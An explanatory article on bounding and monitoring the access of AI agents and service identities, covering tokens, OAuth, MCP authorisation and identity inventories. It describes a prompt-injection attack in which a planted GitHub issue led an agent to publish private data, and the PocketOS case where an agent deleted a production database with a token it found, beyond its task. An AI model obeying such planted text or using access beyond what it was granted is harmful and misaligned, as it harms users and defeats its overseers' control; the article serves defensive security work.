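# Monitoring the access scope of AI agents and service identities

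## What an agent can reach and why it is hard to bound

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages or editing code, and carries them out through tools. The systems it connects to check the identity behind each request, so the agent needs its own account or must borrow someone else's. An account used by software rather than a person is called a service identity (also a non-human or machine identity). Organisations had many of these before language models existed, to run backups, software builds and payroll. Monitoring the access scope of agents and service identities means working out what each one can cause to happen, comparing that with what its job requires, and then removing or watching any excess access.

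Listing everything a payroll program will need to do is tedious but feasible, because the program does the same few things every month. An agent's tasks depend on what people ask it to do, so they can't be listed in advance.

### One assistant, one token

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a programmer who connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a site where many software teams keep their code in project folders called repositories. The assistant connects through the GitHub MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions to a model as tools, using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To log the assistant in, the programmer supplies a classic personal access token with the "repo" OAuth scope. The assistant now has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the programmer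 can open. The programmer then asks it to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which takes two read-only tools.

The identity here is the programmer's GitHub account, to which GitHub assigns access. The token is a credential, a secret that lets whoever holds it act as that identity. The assistant has no identity of its own and uses the programmer's. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token gives its holder the same access as its owner, except where the token's own limits restrict it.

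The distinction between identities and credentials also helps explain why estimates of the number of machine identities differ. CyberArk, which sells identity-security software, reported 82 machine identities for every human one in its *2025 Identity Security Landscape*, a survey of security decision-makers. Entro Security, which sells tools for finding such identities, reported 144 to one in the same year from the systems it scans. Vendors count different things. For example, GitHub lets one user create up to 50 fine-grained tokens, the newer and more restrictable kind, which would add 50 to a machine total based on credentials but nothing to one based on accounts. Both firms also have an interest in reporting a large number. Their ratios are good evidence that software identities far outnumber staff, but not of much else.

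A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading the issues of one repository. A role is a named set of permissions. GitHub's repository roles, from least to most access, are Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Granted access is all the permissions that policy assigns to an identity, directly or through a role or group. An OAuth scope is a label in a token that names a kind of access the token allows. It can limit the access a user already has but can't add to it.

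GitHub's "repo" scope restricts access very little. According to *Scopes for OAuth apps*, it allows an app to read and write code in public and private repositories, manage collaborators and invitations, and access some organisation resources, including team memberships. Nothing the document lists under "repo" gives read access to private code without write access. The documentation for GitHub's MCP server (GitHub, 2026) gives "repo" as the required OAuth scope even for a tool that only fetches the details of automated builds.

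In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, a programmer has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Forty tools across 50 repositories make about 2,000 tool-repository pairs, about 800 of which allow writing. The summary needs only two pairs. The true total is somewhat lower than 2,000 because a few tools, such as one that looks up the user's own profile, do not act on a repository, but the ratio of available to needed pairs is still roughly a thousand to one.

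An identity's granted access is what the policy assigns to it. Its reach is everything it can cause to be done, directly or through other identities, tools and credentials, and can be much larger. For example, software teams often store secrets in a repository's settings, such as the key to the cloud account where the program runs. GitHub's *Secure use* warns that anyone who can write to a repository can also read all the secrets configured there. The reach of people who edit the code may therefore include the cloud account, although nobody decided that they should have access to it. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for nearly the same idea. They define it as every pairing of an operation with a resource that the agent can bring about at a given moment, directly or through a credential or a tool server. The nearest term in the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's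 older paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is "domain", which covers only the objects that an identity can access directly.

Used access, finally, is the part of its reach that an identity exercised in a stated period, as logs show. If the programmer asked for nothing but that one summary in March, used access for March is two pairs out of 2,000. (Large unused shares are common well beyond this example.)

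The list of tools an agent is shown is a poor guide to any of these quantities. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server hides tools that a classic token's OAuth scopes do not cover. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and GitHub's API rejects calls the token does not permit, so an assistant may be shown 40 tools but be able to use only two. It is more dangerous when the token permits more than the list shows. The server's read-only mode is worth switching on, but it removes the write tools from the list while the token still permits writes. Parkinson and colleagues include tool servers among the components that a defender should treat as potentially hostile, because a server can do everything its credential allows.

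### The planted issue

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on almost exactly this arrangement. The security firm's researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Anyone can file an issue on a public GitHub repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for any agent that read it, a technique called prompt injection. Then, playing the account's owner, they asked the assistant to look at the open issues. The assistant read the planted text, copied material from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could see it. The material included the names of private projects, the owner's plans to move abroad, and the owner's salary.

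The demonstration used a staged account and the write-up gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would. A watchful owner might also have stopped it, since Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, although Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop looking. The attack needed no bug in the server because the token permitted every call the assistant made. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise attributes the exposure to the agent working on the user's account, which let it see the private material.

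*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about the demonstration, names the three ingredients of what it calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Each is ordinary by itself, so a reviewer who checks permissions one at a time will find nothing to object to.

If the programmer had issued a fine-grained token with read access to only the public repository, the assistant would still have read the planted text and might well have tried to follow it. But GitHub would have refused the request for the private repositories, and also the pull request, because opening one requires write access. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such a token would have prevented the attack, and their reasoning is sound. Most of the protection comes from limiting the token to one repository, because even with write access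 there, the assistant would have had nothing from the private repositories to publish. The limit does not keep hostile text out, because every fine-grained token can read all public repositories on GitHub. It also does not cover credentials that the assistant may hold for other systems.

People still use classic tokens partly because the replacement, fine-grained tokens, has gaps. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens wherever possible but says they cannot be used to contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member, or to access several organisations at once. Invariant Labs advises limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but says token permissions are often too rigid. It also recommends software that checks each call as the agent works; one of its sample rules limits an agent to a single repository per session. The firm sells that software, but its complaint about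 rigidity is fair, as the programmer's next two requests show.

### Least privilege meets a changing job

The classic token breaks the principle of least privilege, the sixth of eight design principles for protecting information in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. The principle holds that programs and users should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017) reprints the page in *CSE 127*, a university course in computer security. The paper's main reason for the principle is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also means that fewer privileged programs can interfere with one another, and that there are fewer programs to audit when someone may have misused a privilege.

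The same page states that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because normal use seldom involves them. The programmer with the classic token could have collected issue summaries for a year without any sign that something was wrong.

The standard "necessary to complete the job" assumes that someone can specify the job, which is hard with agents for several reasons. Users state tasks in ordinary language, and a request such as "fix the failing build" does not come with a list of permissions. Access needs also change between requests. Parkinson and colleagues imagine a programmer who asks an agent for an issue summary and then makes this request. The summary did not need write access to code, but the fix does, and the next request may need a different repository. A token scoped exactly to the first request will not work for the second, so it is tempting to issue a broad one.

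The model chooses its tools as it works, and what it finds can create new subgoals, so a reviewer cannot tell from the program what steps it will take, as one could with a payroll job. Models also sometimes choose a more powerful tool than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six agents did so in over 30% of cases.

A conventional program can treat the contents of a bug report as data to store or display, but a language model reads the report together with the user's request, and words in the report can change what it does next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the services an agent reads from therefore have two roles. For example, an agent needs permission to open an email inbox, and strangers can leave instructions for it there.

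Finally, one agent serves many tasks. If task *i* needs the set of permissions *Nᵢ*, a fixed grant that supports all of them must contain the union of the sets, and during task *i* the idle part of the grant is at least

|*N*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Nₖ*| − |*Nᵢ*|.

An agent that handles ten tasks, each needing two permissions that no other task uses, requires a grant of 20 permissions. During any one task, 18 of them (90%) are surplus. This happens even when nobody has been careless in granting access, and adding an eleventh such task increases the surplus proportion. Splitting the work among narrower agents helps, as do credentials that last for only one task, but both require someone to define in advance what each task involves.

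### Error, hijacking and overreach

Broad access does no harm by itself, but it increases the harm from three causes. These are worth separating because they depend on different parts of an agent's access.

Error is the cause Saltzer and Schroeder chiefly had in mind. The agent might misread the request, confuse two repositories with similar names, or overwrite a file that somebody needed. The permissions that matter most here are the ones to change or destroy things, the 800 or so write pairs in the example, since a mistaken read usually does little harm. The "repo" token is slightly safer in this respect than it looks, because GitHub requires a separate OAuth scope to delete a whole repository.

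Invariant Labs demonstrated that outsiders can hijack an agent, and in such attacks read access can be as dangerous as write access. The outsider who files the issue has no access to the private repositories, but the assistant does, so the outsider works through the assistant. Security researchers call an intermediary in this position a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues argue that the problem has returned because the user who asked, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. A valid token identifies the calling account but not the person whose wishes the call carries out, so they class prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of the model. Better-trained models may follow planted instructions less often, but Invariant Labs found that a model with extensive safety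 training was still susceptible. A limit on the token applies however the model responds.

An agent can overreach without any outsider's involvement, by going beyond its instructions while pursuing its task or a goal it has substituted for it. Anthropic, in a July 2026 disclosure, and OpenAI, in an August 2026 technical report, both described agents that had accessed the systems of outside organisations without authorisation during evaluations.

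A list of granted permissions is least reassuring against overreach, because an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try routes that nobody thought of as access. Parkinson and colleagues propose a defence that treats the model as a possible adversary and has a separate component issue every credential. The defence requires every route by which the agent can act to pass through that component, which they call their most demanding assumption. Tools can contain their own credentials, servers can retain tokens after the task that needed them, and a confused deputy can act for the agent with authority the agent was never granted. The issuing component can measure only the access it has issued, and they say that how to account soundly for the rest is still a research question.

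## Granting access to an agent

An organisation that sets up an agent first has to decide which identity the agent will use. The agent can use a person's login, share a service account with other programs, or have its own identity, with or without acting for a named user. The choice affects what the agent can do and whether anyone can later tell who was responsible for its actions.

Fernhill is an invented company with 40 employees that sells garden furniture online. Maya, a support clerk, has six permissions: she can read orders, read customer records, edit customer records, issue refunds, read support mail and send support mail. Fernhill also has a support assistant, an AI agent that both the clerks and the warehouse staff use. The company thinks the assistant needs five permissions: to read orders, read customer records, send support mail, read stock levels and change stock levels. Maya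 has the first three of these.

| Arrangement | Permissions that apply | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses Maya's login | Maya's six | Maya |
| The assistant shares a service account | Everything the account holds for all its programs | The account |
| The assistant has its own identity | The assistant's five | The assistant |
| The assistant has its own identity and acts for Maya | The three that both hold | The assistant and Maya |

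A borrowed login is the quickest to set up, and the programmer with the GitHub token used one. At Fernhill it would let the assistant issue refunds, which the company never intended, and those refunds would appear in the log under Maya's name. A shared service account must have every permission that any of its programs needs. If the program that prepares the payroll report uses the same account, the assistant can read salaries too, and an investigator who finds a strange log entry can't tell which program made it.

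If the assistant has its own identity, Fernhill chooses its permissions, and its actions appear under its own name. But the stock system checks only the assistant's permissions. Maya can't change stock levels herself, but she can ask the assistant to, and a warehouse worker can ask it for a customer's address. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, even though no one has planted instructions. A separate identity suits jobs that no particular person requests, such as an hourly stock count, because there is no user whose permissions could limit the agent.

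### The overlap and the union

When the assistant acts for Maya, two of Fernhill's decisions apply at once: what its clerks may do, and what its agent may do. Surapani and colleagues point out that these can conflict in either direction. A user may request something that the operator's policy prohibits, and an operator may equip an agent with tools that a particular user has no right to use. Only the overlap respects both decisions. If *U* is the set of Maya's permissions, *A* the assistant's, and *D* the set she has agreed to delegate for this task, the assistant should be able to use

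*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *D*.

The union of *U* and *A* contains eight permissions instead of three. It lets Maya control stock levels and lets the assistant issue refunds. A system can end up with the union without anyone choosing it. Suppose the assistant holds one token for its own identity and another for Maya's, and its software retries any refused call with the other token. The stock system rejects Maya's token and accepts the assistant's, while the payment system does the reverse. Each system has applied its policy correctly, but the assistant has all eight permissions.

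The overlap limits the assistant to things Maya could have done anyway, but that does not make it safe. Its three permissions include reading customer records and sending mail, so planted text could make it send a customer's address to a stranger. An agent that reads several systems may also combine their data into an answer that nobody would have given Maya, even though she is allowed to read each part. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such aggregation among the main unsolved problems in the field.

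### One request, step by step

When Maya asks whether order 5512 has shipped, the assistant first has to prove that it is the support assistant. The traditional method is to store a secret in a file, but anything that can read the file can pose as the program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) instead gives running programs, or workloads, cryptographic identities. SPIRE, the software that implements it, checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is on, and then issues a short-lived certificate or token. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists SPIFFE as one way to identify agents. SPIFFE can establish which program is running, but not whether the model inside is following Maya's request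 or a stranger's.

Next, the assistant asks for Maya's consent, following a standard called OAuth. It sends her browser to Fernhill's authorisation server, the program that checks logins and issues tokens. She logs in there, so the assistant never handles her password. A page then shows her the assistant's name and the OAuth scope it wants, "orders.read". If she agrees, the server gives the assistant a one-time code, and the assistant proves its identity again to exchange the code for a token. The access Maya has granted is still broader than her request, because the scope covers reading orders in general and she asked about one.

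The token identifies Maya as the user and the assistant as the program acting for her. Its audience, the service that should accept it, is the order system. Other services should reject the token if a service that receives it tries to use it elsewhere. The token carries the one OAuth scope and expires after ten minutes to limit how long a thief could use it.

The order system checks that the token is genuine, comes from Fernhill's authorisation server, has the right audience, has not expired, and carries an OAuth scope that covers reading orders. It must then look up whether Maya may read order 5512 and whether the assistant may read orders. These two lookups produce the overlap between Maya's permissions and the assistant's. OAuth leaves them to the service, and a service that skips them may show the assistant every order in the company. If all the checks succeed, the order system returns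 the order and logs both names.

### Passing the request on

The order system may need to query a delivery system for the parcel's location. It shouldn't forward the token it received, because the delivery system isn't that token's audience. Token exchange, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets the order system send the token to the authorisation server and receive a new one for the delivery system.

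The standard allows two kinds of result. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Maya, so the delivery system treats the request as hers and its log shows nobody else. With delegation, the token also identifies the program acting for her. An organisation that sets up impersonation can lose its agents' identities from the log at the first exchange, even if it has given each agent its own.

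The same mechanism applies when one agent calls another. Suppose the support assistant passes part of Maya's request to a records agent. Maya and the records agent can both read and edit customer records, but the support assistant can only read them, so all three share only read access. If the customer database checks only the permissions of Maya and the records agent, it will allow an edit that the support assistant couldn't have made itself.

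Token exchange doesn't prevent this automatically. A token can list the earlier agents in a chain, but under RFC 8693 the service that receives it must base its decision only on the user and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as information. The authorisation server therefore has to narrow the access at each exchange. Surapani and colleagues state that in a well-formed system, authority only shrinks as it is passed along. They add that delegation can branch and merge, and that sub-agents may hold their own credentials. An authorisation server can't narrow a credential that a sub-agent already has.

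### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which uses OAuth. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) lists binding each token to an audience among its requirements. The protocol's November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added incremental consent, which lets an agent start with few OAuth scopes and request another when a server demands it. Incremental consent would have suited the programmer who asked for an issue summary and then for a fix.

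The current version appeared on 28 July 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), strengthens authorisation. Many of the changes concern agents that deal with many servers. A hostile server could try to make the agent's software send it a code or credential that belongs to another server. The software must now check which authorisation server sent a response, whenever the response includes that information. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that credentials a client program gets from one authorisation server remain bound to that server.

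The new version also removes sessions, in which a server remembered a connection from one call to the next. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something now issues a handle, an identifier that the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. The handle may therefore pass through the model, and planted text could cause the model to reveal it or try a different one. Treating possession of a handle as proof of permission would be a serious mistake, so the server should check the token on every call.

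In June 2026 the protocol gained an option that removes most consent pages. A company's identity provider, the system through which its staff log in, grants access to the servers that the company has approved. Raj calls this "zero-touch OAuth". Administrators are probably better judges of a server than a clerk in a hurry. But a grant they make in advance for everybody, like any grant that serves many tasks, gives more access than a single task needs.

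### Where the standards stand

OAuth 2.0 and token exchange are finished standards. The Model Context Protocol follows OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft when Booth and colleagues wrote in February 2026. Zero-touch OAuth uses ID-JAG, a proposal that the IETF's OAuth working group adopted as a draft in 2025.

Proposals specific to agents have had less scrutiny. *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a 2025 IETF draft, would identify the particular agent in the request for consent, so that the user knows which one will act. An ordinary OAuth request identifies only the application, which may run many agents. Anyone may submit an IETF draft, though, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. A vendor that advertises support for one on agent identity may be supporting a document that few people have agreed to.

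NIST has so far mostly asked questions. In a draft open for public comment until 2 April 2026, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to handle authority to act "on behalf of" a user, and how to bind an agent's identity to a person's. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, they are considering OpenID Connect, which carries information about who has logged in, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts. They also list Next Generation Access Control, which represents policies as a graph. The first project would cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted sources.

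The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk by one of the paper's authors. The talk, on 10 November 2026, is to cover what NIST learned from the responses and how they shaped a planned project to demonstrate agent identification and authorisation. The project is eventually to produce a practice guide with example implementations. Until the guide appears, an organisation has to put together its own arrangement from standards written mostly for other software.

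### Approval by people

A person consents through OAuth once for each grant. Many agents also ask a person to approve individual actions, hoping the person will stop a bad one that the token allows. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives the rate as 97% by August 2026.

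Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A direct test is more informative. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports that testers caught a disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). A classifier that reviews actions in place of the user blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is the best evidence of fatigue. Anthropic was using its results to justify making the classifier the default, so independent replication would be welcome. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so people may be much better at judging one plan than fifty separate commands.

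If people tire of answering permission requests, software might learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 205 people in the United States in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about what data it could share with tools, such as a travel-booking service. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that occasion only and have the assistant ask again the next time. Five of the questions were about data that the tool didn't need. The researchers then built a predictor that gave a language model a participant's earlier decisions, together with predictions from a second model that had learned from people with similar preferences.

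The predictor got 85.1% of decisions right. The paper also reports 94.4% accuracy, but only on the 25.9% of requests where the predictor was most confident, so people would still have to answer the other three-quarters. With no history of a participant's decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, which is lower than a program would have achieved by always sharing. Such a program would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data allowed sharing.

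Even with the full history, the predictor shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person would have withheld it, which is the important mistake for access control. Real use would probably be harder, because Wu and colleagues scored the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers and left out every case where the participant wanted the assistant to ask again. A perfect predictor would still reproduce people's tendency to allow too much. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

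Users can also write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with approving actions one at a time. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond that, for example by reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

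Some participants approved or refused each action. For others, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%. Those who judged every action blocked 59.6%, and those who had the model's help blocked 53.9%. After statistical adjustment, rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but this difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

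Most of the weakness came from "ask" rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had to make those decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they then saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without affecting any necessary one, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to leave the decision until later. Yan argues that an "ask" rule postpones a decision and shouldn't count as a limit.

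The study took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, although the shortfall was larger (25.0 points) among the people recruited before that. The conditions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why rule-writers approved more. I would put more weight on the simpler finding that even people who judged every action let through about 40% of the overreach.

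The case for prompts is therefore strongest where they are rare and the action is serious. They can't replace a limit on the token.

### The PocketOS token

PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental firms. An AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Two people with first-hand knowledge have written about it. The company's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, the firm that hosted the database, wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

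The accounts agree on the main events. The agent, which Crane identifies as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It found a Railway token on the user's machine, in a file that Crane says was unrelated to the task, and sent one deletion request, which Railway's API carried out at once. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion.

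Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains and did not know it could delete a production volume. Abdelwahab confirms that it was an account token, the broadest kind Railway offers, and concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

Crane and Abdelwahab give conflicting accounts of whether PocketOS could have chosen narrower access. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, tokens limited to one project that users can restrict further to one environment, and OAuth for outside applications. On that evidence, Crane's claim is too strong. But Crane also wanted tokens that permit only certain operations, and Abdelwahab describes none apart from OAuth. A project token restricted to production might also have been able to delete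 the volume.

They also differ on the damage. Crane, writing about 30 hours afterwards, said that the backups were deleted along with the volume and that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had kept separate disaster backups, that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that the customer had all its data back. Timing explains most of this difference. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours.

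The "confession" in Crane's title is text that the agent produced when he asked for an explanation. It lists the safety rules the agent had broken and includes a statement that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what caused its behaviour, so the text is weak evidence about why the agent acted. It does illustrate that the project's written rules against destructive commands could not restrict the token.

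Of the four arrangements, the agent was using a borrowed login. Abdelwahab notes that the API treated its request like one from a person at a command line or an automated build. With a token limited to the staging environment, the API would probably have refused the deletion. But issuing the agent such a token would have achieved little while the account token remained in a file it could read. PocketOS had not granted the agent the account token for its task, and would have had to search the machine for stored credentials to learn that the agent could use it.

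## Listing identities and drawing the access graph

The agent at PocketOS did its damage with a token the company had never meant it to use. To find such access beforehand, an organisation needs an inventory of its agents and service identities, with the credentials each can use. No single system contains all of this, so someone has to assemble it from several sources.

### Where to look

| Source | What it lists | What it misses |
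|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity system | Accounts, groups and roles, with their permissions | Agents that use a person's login or share an account |
| OAuth consents | Applications that people have allowed to act for them, with the OAuth scopes | Agents that connect with a pasted key or personal access token |
| Tool-server configurations | The tool servers an agent connects to, and often the credentials it uses | Files on machines that nobody searched, and what the credentials permit |
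| Secret stores | Keys and passwords, and who can fetch them | Copies kept elsewhere, like the one at PocketOS |
| Code repositories | Agent programs, automated builds, and secrets left in the code | Agents that staff set up inside a purchased product |
| Sign-in logs | Identities that have logged in, and when | Idle identities, and agents that work under a person's name |

The identity system is the natural place to start because it records permissions as well as names, but its list of accounts is not a list of agents, since many agents have no identity of their own. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked 228 IT and security professionals how their organisations represent an agent that takes an action. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 52% use an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 31% a person's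 identity, and 36% the agent's own identity. Many organisations use several of these methods at once. Aembit, which sells access controls for software identities, sponsored the survey, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

Logs have the same weakness. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) describes a survey of 2,800 security staff by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which 53% said their logs record agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token.

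The second pass therefore starts from credentials. For each key or token, someone works out which identity it gives access to, what it permits, and which people and programs can read it.

The results then need merging. Fernhill's support agent, the assistant Maya uses, has an account in the identity system, appears in the list of OAuth consents because Maya approved it, and appears in a tool-server configuration. It should have one entry in the inventory, with all its credentials attached.

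### What to record

Each entry needs an owner, a purpose, the credentials, their expiry dates, and the people or programs that may instruct the agent. Fernhill also has a scheduling agent, which books deliveries and starts jobs overnight. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Operations manager |
| Purpose | Book deliveries; start the invoice run and the software builds |
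| Credentials | A token for the delivery calendar; keys to the invoice bot's and build runner's accounts |
| Expiry | Token: 31 December. Keys: never |
| Who may instruct it | The developer |

The owner is the person who can say whether the agent still needs its access. In the Aembit survey, 15% of respondents were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unwanted. Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* advises security teams to immediately review any account without a clear owner or business justification.

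The expiry dates help to identify standing access, which an identity holds permanently, whether or not it needs that access for a task. Many organisations would struggle to fill in these dates. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that in a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 15% of respondents did not know how often they replaced machine credentials. Another 59% replaced fewer than half of them each quarter, often because they feared that a new key would break a running service.

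No standard yet specifies which fields to include. Booth and colleagues ask what metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether it should stay fixed or change with the task. Some agents create sub-agents that exist only for one part of a job, and an organisation could hardly write an entry for each. It could instead register the parent agent and record what its sub-agents are allowed to do.

### Agents that nobody registered

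The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key not in it. This blocks an unregistered agent that presents its own key, but not one that uses a registered developer's token, because the token identifies only the developer.

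Security teams therefore have to look for agents as well as accounts. They can scan laptops and servers for known agent programs, check network traffic for connections to model providers, and search expenses for subscriptions. They can also check logs for activity that is recorded as a person's but is too fast to be human. These searches find different agents. For example, a laptop scan will miss an agent that runs inside an online service, and so will a check of office network traffic, because the agent's connection to its model doesn't pass through that network.

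*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a large American company turned on a laptop scan in August and found 18,000 active agents, but had approved 300. The figure covers a single customer and comes from the president of CrowdStrike, who was launching CrowdStrike's product for finding agents. Many of the 18,000 may be copies of a few programs on thousands of laptops, since the article names coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor.

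Broader evidence comes from a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals, conducted in January. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents, and 41% had done so more than once. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by products with built-in automation and developer-created workflows (40% each). A search confined to laptops or to code would therefore miss many of them.

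The 82% need not contradict the 68% who were confident that they could see their agents, although the association's press release presents them as contradictory. A company that searches well will find agents it did not know about, while one that never searches will report none. A survey by Delinea, another seller of identity security, gives a better sign of overconfidence. Help Net Security reports that 82% of Delinea's respondents were confident that they could discover software identities with access to production systems, but fewer than a third checked what those identities were doing in real time.

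Other surveys used different questions and got different figures. In Delinea's survey, 53% of respondents regularly came across unauthorised AI tools and agents. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 99% had found "ungoverned AI" in the past year, a category that can include much more than agents, and only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. All the sponsors sell products meant to address the problem. The surveys agree well enough to show that unregistered agents are common, but they don't measure what share of an organisation's agents a typical inventory misses, because they count organisations that found at least one.

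An organisation can estimate that share for itself with a method that ecologists use to count animals. It needs two searches that work independently. If the first finds *a* identities, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*.

The second search found a fraction *m*/*a* of the identities already known, so it probably found about the same fraction of all identities. Suppose Fernhill's identity system lists the invoice bot, the build runner, the support agent and the backup account, while its secret store contains keys for the build runner, the backup account and a reporting agent. Two identities appear in both, so the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Fernhill has found five, which suggests that one is missing. The missing identity is the scheduling agent, whose credentials are in a configuration file on a laptop.

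The estimate is very rough with numbers this small, and real searches are seldom independent. A careful team tends both to register its agent and to store the keys properly, so the searches overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

### What a tool server can do

A tool-server configuration lists the servers an agent connects to but doesn't show what their code does. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li et al., 2025) parsed the source code of 2,562 Model Context Protocol servers from MCP Market, a public directory, to find calls that use four kinds of resource: files, memory, the network, and the operating system (for instance, to start another program).

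The researchers found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls in 1,237 (48%), file calls in 613 (24%) and memory calls in 25 (1%). These calls are often legitimate, since a server that fetches web pages must use the network. But MCP servers typically run directly on the user's machine with little isolation, so one that can start programs may be able to do nearly anything its user can. One server they examined, which publishes blog posts, ran commands without properly checking its input, so an attacker could have used it to run their own commands and read the credentials in a repository.

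Li and colleagues conclude that less popular servers are riskier, because those with ten or fewer stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) accounted for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. This appears to be a mistake. The totals for the star groups add up to 2,562, the number of servers in the sample, so they seem to count servers. Read that way, the figures show the reverse for system calls:

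| GitHub stars | Servers | Servers with system calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 834 (45%) |
| 11–100 | 504 | 238 (47%) |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 112 (68%) |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 43 (91%) |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 10 (100%) |

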